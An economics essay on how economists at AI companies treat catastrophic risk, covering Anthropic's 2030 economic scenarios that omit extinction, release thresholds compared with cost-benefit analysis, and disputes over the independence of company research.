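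The companies' silence about the algorithm has a cost too. Suppose only a quarter of systems use it. If its name were public, the owners of the rest could keep to their old timetable and save $16.5 billion, but attackers would also learn where to look. If an attack would cause a $1 trillion loss, secrecy is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by at least 1.65 percentage points. Bitcoin's owners don't know whether they are affected, because the companies' statement neither includes nor rules out the type of mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures depend on. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then fell back, according to The Rupture Brief. Those swings were mostly a pecuniary externality, shifting money between buyers and sellers, whereas the risk of forged signatures is a real externality.

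Some people can't protect themselves, however much they spend. DiMolfetta reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. New encryption can't protect copies already stored. If the method leaks, the people who sent those messages will bear the loss. They had no part in the discovery or in the decision about what to disclose, which the companies made in close consultation with the US government.

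The weaknesses might also have been an asset to that government, because a spy agency that knew of them could try to read other countries' messages. A public call to replace the old encryption also helps rivals protect themselves. An analysis limited to American interests would count the lost intelligence as a cost of disclosure, while a worldwide analysis would weigh that loss against the privacy foreigners gain.

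A Pigouvian tax would work badly here. If the government charged the companies $22 billion for the early replacement, the next lab to find such a weakness would be better off saying nothing, and others could still find it. Pigou's bounty for unpaid benefits would fit better, as a reward for reporting weaknesses privately and early. Labs would still need a separate reason to guard what they find and to stop their commercial models from finding the same weaknesses for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening both kinds of protection at their own expense, although most of the benefit goes to other people.

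## What economists at AI companies do about catastrophic risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ economists. Most of these economists' published work measures who uses AI, how it changes jobs and how much it could add to growth. Little of it concerns the chance of a catastrophe, which some of their colleagues put above 10%.

### Who the economists are

OpenAI (2024) appointed Ronnie Chatterji as its first chief economist, to study AI's economic effects and help spread its benefits. His team has published research on how people use ChatGPT and how AI agents change work. Gizmodo reports that the team also estimated that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist*, listed under finance, offers $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus shares. Applicants need expertise in macroeconomics, the labour market or measuring AI's effects.

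In June 2026, OpenAI opened a programme for outside researchers in fields such as productivity, education, public finance and inequality (OpenAI, 2026). It also has three part-time economists in residence, including Avinash Collis, who helped run the surveys of how much money people would accept to give up chatbots.

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models at work. Anthropic's job posting *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* offers up to $405,000 a year for someone to model an economy with far more powerful AI. The eight listed duties include forecasting GDP, productivity and unemployment, and none mentions catastrophic risk.

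Google DeepMind has an economist to study the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Its *Director AGI Economics* (2026) describes research on the future of scarcity and "the distribution of power and resources". Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) reports that the company hired Alex Imas for the post in May 2026 to study labour markets and the distribution of wealth. The distribution of power bears on existential risk because people could survive the arrival of AGI and still lose control of their future.

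The companies' data partly explains what their economists study. Anthropic can observe millions of people using Claude to write code or draft letters, but it has no data on human extinction. Pricing a catastrophe also takes different skills, such as valuing lives and designing insurance, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention these in the duties they advertise. Job advertisements don't cover everything that economists do, however, and at least one of Anthropic's collaborators has those skills.

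### Three scenarios without probabilities

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic released on September 9, 2026, is the most detailed forecast from any of these teams. Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. They make assumptions about how many tasks AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. From these they calculate output, wages and unemployment. The table combines results from Anthropic's interactive version of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, and from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

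| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that use AI in 2030 | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| US GDP in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | Almost unchanged | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion. In the extreme scenario it would be $44.4 trillion, a gain of $10.9 trillion, or about $32,000 per American. The whole gain would go to the owners of capital. Workers as a group would earn about $20.1 trillion either way, because their share of GDP would be 60% without AI and 45.2% with it.

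That division matters if the same AI could kill everyone. An office worker with no savings would earn less than she would without AI and bear as much of the risk as a shareholder. The change could still pass the compensation test, because the owners could compensate her and remain better off, but someone would have to make them pay. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its research institute, expects rapid growth to bring in enough tax revenue to help displaced workers. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

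Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations, assign them no probabilities, and list catastrophic risks first among their examples of what they left out. They also leave out some ways AI could speed up AI research. Research in the model depends on physical tasks that AI can't do, so faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, and runaway growth is impossible. Yet according to Anthropic's guide to the model, the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Many safety researchers fear that people would lose control of AI through such self-improvement, a risk the model omits even though it includes the output of self-improving AI.

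Economists' objections to the model have mostly been about growth. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model assumes somebody can buy everything the economy produces, although workers who lose their jobs would spend less. She also describes an essay in which Imas and the economist Ben Moll dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years.

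Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft. Anthropic lists the criticisms it has not yet resolved, none of which concerns the omission of catastrophe. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Can a forecast leave out extinction?

The night before Anthropic released the scenarios, its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, publicly agreed and put the probability at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His fear concerns future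 systems, and he called the risk from existing models low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Fortune (2026) reported that he was posting in a personal capacity.

The timing drew ridicule. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* complained that users could push the model to an economy 50% larger with nearly 30% unemployment, but not to one in which everybody dies. The writer Cal Newport attacked the company's conduct more broadly in a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Other critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. If those critics are right, it was reasonable to leave extinction out of the forecast,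 and the warnings were the problem.

Charles Jones, one of the five co-authors, wrote both *The A.I. Dilemma* and the paper on how much to spend to reduce AI's existential risk, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the omission.

A better defence is that it is useful to ask separately how much the economy would grow without a catastrophe. An official designing unemployment insurance can ignore extinction, because it would leave nobody to claim benefits. She needs to know how many people might lose their jobs if humanity survives, and a forecast that assumes survival gives her a number to plan for.

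Including extinction would change the extreme scenario's GDP forecast only a little. Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is a risk of about 4% by the end of 2030. If output after extinction counts as zero, the expected gain in GDP falls from 32% to 27%. Economists disagree far more than that about how quickly firms will adopt AI.

The defence fails when people use the forecast to judge whether a scenario is desirable, because GDP counts what people produce but not the value of staying alive. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 4% risk of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $136 trillion, more than 12 times the extra output in 2030. The next table shows how long that extra output would have to continue at its 2030 level to make up for different risks, assuming no discounting and that every dollar is worth the same.

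| Risk of killing all Americans | Expected loss | Time needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | 4 months |
| 1% | $34 trillion | 3 years |
| 4% | $136 trillion | 12 years |
| 10% | $340 trillion | 31 years |

The GDP forecast is the same in every row of the table, but the extreme scenario looks well worth the risk at the top and reckless at the bottom. Anthropic writes that the main challenge in this scenario is "making sure the benefits are broadly shared", which is true only if the catastrophic risk is small enough to ignore.

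An economist can leave a risk out of a comparison when it is equally likely in every scenario. A forecast comparing house prices on two streets can omit the chance that the whole town burns down. But if the extreme scenario requires self-improving AI and the modest one does not, their risks are unlikely to be the same. Comparing them without those risks makes the extreme scenario look better than it is.

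Disasters that people survive matter for the growth forecast itself. According to Nolan, Moll thinks explosive growth requires several things to go right, including avoiding major AI-related cyber incidents that undermine trust and investment. A 10% chance of a disaster that lowers 2030 output by a fifth would reduce expected GDP by 2%, enough to cancel the entire gain in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues could add such a disaster to their forecast without deciding how much a life is worth or how large a loss extinction would be.

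Some economists have charted the worst case. Moneywise describes a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which one line shows an AI boom and another falls to zero. The falling line at least makes readers aware of that outcome, but they would still need its probability to use it in a decision.

### Pricing risk and slowing the spread of AI

Anthropic (2026) also raises some of these questions in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, a research agenda published in May. The agenda covers the economy, security threats, the behaviour of AI systems in use, and AI's role in AI research. The institute studies AI's effects using information from inside the company. Anthropic expects the results to shape its decisions and to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit.

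On security threats, Anthropic asks whether there are "new ways of pricing risk" that would prepare society for predictable dangers, such as more effective cyberattacks. The effect of a price depends on who pays it. If insurers charge hospitals more for running outdated software, hospitals will update it. But the company whose model finds the flaws for an attacker pays nothing extra, so it has no new reason to be careful.

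Anthropic also asks whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Suppose delaying AI control of power grids by a year would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of a $5 trillion blackout by half a percentage point. The delay would prevent $25 billion in losses on average, more than it would cost. The same delay in advertising might cost as much and prevent no disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend this kind of sector-by-sector caution for technologies whose dangers people discover over time.

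If AI companies agreed to charge power companies more, they would slow adoption and might also raise their own profits, as a cartel does. A tax on the same sales could slow adoption just as much, but the revenue would go to the public. Neither measure would reduce the danger from a model that escapes control before its developer sells it. Anthropic's agenda includes a separate question about that danger, which is at what points people could slow a sudden acceleration in AI research and whether governments or companies should have the power to do it.

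The agenda also covers external benefits. Anthropic observes that markets direct improvements in AI towards private profit, so fields such as drug discovery get less investment than their value to society justifies. Pigou proposed bounties, or subsidies, for activities with external benefits like these. Anthropic asks whether AI developers could correct for the underinvestment.

Anthropic's policy proposals address job losses and catastrophic risk separately. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents an economic framework with different measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels. Alongside it, Anthropic has committed $200 million to economic policy research and $150 million to early-career fellowships. Neither the unemployment tiers nor this funding depends on how dangerous the technology is. A separate framework for advanced AI covers independent testing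 and would let the government block dangerous releases.

### How companies decide what to release

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A company lists abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before further development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published such frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger that remains given its models' abilities and safeguards.

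A threshold and a cost-benefit analysis can give opposite answers. The next table compares two invented models, counting each American life at $10 million.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a listed threshold | No | Yes |
| Chance of killing all Americans | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected loss | $68 billion | $17 billion |
| Benefits | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| Decision under the threshold | Release | Add safeguards first |
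| Decision if benefits must exceed expected loss | Hold back | Release |

Model A could be the more dangerous one because its danger comes from an ability that nobody thought to list. Model B's benefits far exceed its expected harm, but delaying its release to add better safeguards could still be worthwhile. If the delay cost $10 billion and the safeguards removed nine-tenths of the risk, they would prevent $15.3 billion in expected harm, so a full cost-benefit analysis would favour adding them too. The two methods conflict over model B only when the safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent.

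Thresholds are easier to check than estimates of catastrophic risk. Testers can find out whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus, but nobody can confirm that its chance of killing everyone is 1 in 200,000. A company can also set a threshold before it knows how much money a model will make. If it estimated costs and benefits only once the model was ready, executives with $10 billion at stake would have a reason to prefer the lowest estimate of the risk.

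Such simple thresholds can treat very different harms as equal. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster that killed 8,000 people and one that killed eight billion would both qualify, although the larger one would count as a million times worse in a cost-benefit analysis. Thresholds also apply to one model at a time. If each of 20 releases passes with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 2%.

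OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In economic terms, this is marginal reasoning, since a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But each company can then cite the other's release to justify its own, and standards drift towards those of the least careful developer.

Companies that use thresholds have to put a price on risk, because someone must decide where each threshold lies and when safeguards are good enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year, partly because it turns away honest biologists, and guards against a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. By the break-even method, the safeguard is worth keeping if it cuts the yearly chance of that pandemic by at least 1 in 20,000. Company economists could publish such figures for each safeguard. Outsiders could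 then check whether a company spends consistently, even if nobody knew the true risk.

### Private data and employers' interests

Economists inside AI companies can see things that outsiders can't, such as which tasks people hand over to AI and how fast their company's research is accelerating. Outside researchers can apply for OpenAI's data through its programme, which requires agreed milestones, rules for handling data and a review process. The programme widens access, but OpenAI still chooses the projects.

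A company can mislead the public without publishing anything false. Suppose its economists complete ten sound studies, five showing that AI does harm and five showing that it does good. If the company publishes all five favourable studies but only one of the others, readers see five favourable results out of six. Employees who own shares in the company may also hesitate to publish work that would lower the share price.

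Tom Cunningham, an economist who helped write OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, left the company in September 2025. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four unnamed people who said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. In a parting message, Cunningham reportedly wrote of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He declined to comment to WIRED.

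According to Particle News, OpenAI disputed the criticism and said its economic research had expanded under Chatterji. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems. That is a sensible aim for a business but a poor reason to hold back a finding, since a problem can be real before anyone has a solution. The economists reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the team acknowledges that a small group inside an AI lab can't be "the sole source of truth".

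The reported dispute concerned economic harm, so it is only indirect evidence about research on catastrophe. Cunningham's next job, at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is more relevant evidence. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he works on how long a task AI can complete and on models of self-improving AI. Those models cover the feedback that Korinek and colleagues left out. He was also one of the economists who commented on their draft.

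AI companies don't always suppress bad news. Anthropic published a scenario in which nearly 12% of the workforce is unemployed, and Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings while working there. A company may also gain from exaggerating AI's effects as well as from playing down its risks. Forecasts of explosive growth can attract investors, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, two months after it released its scenarios, according to The Straits Times. Fear of catastrophe can also make a product look powerful. Readers who know only that a company paid for a study therefore can't tell which way it may be biased. They would learn more if the company committed to publishing each study before its economists knew the results.

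### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, economists from universities and AI companies made a joint public statement about AI. Korinek and Cunningham organised it with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

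The three-paragraph statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It names one risk, large-scale job displacement, and one opportunity, higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

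The 2026 statement does not mention extinction, engineered pandemics, cyberattacks or loss of control. Guardrails could include measures against all of these, but the stated purpose is an economy in which AI works alongside people. By contrast, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The 2026 statement also does not propose a tax, a standard or a sum of money. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes its broad support to wording that is "tight and vague". Economists who disagree about the size of AI's effects could all sign it.

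That vagueness also drew criticism. Noahpinion discussed the statement in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, a title that quotes the "politician's fallacy". John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replied that developers are already steering AI towards replacing people, so the first priority should be to steer it elsewhere.

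Cochrane's objection is strong for jobs, because a government can wait to see which workers lose out and then help them. It is weaker for a disaster that leaves no chance to respond. When steam boilers exploded and killed people, by contrast, engineers learned from the wreckage. The statement left out extinction, so the argument that followed was mostly about workers and growth. A government could follow all of the statement's explicit recommendations, by tracking employment and encouraging AI that helps workers, and still spend nothing on preventing a catastrophe.
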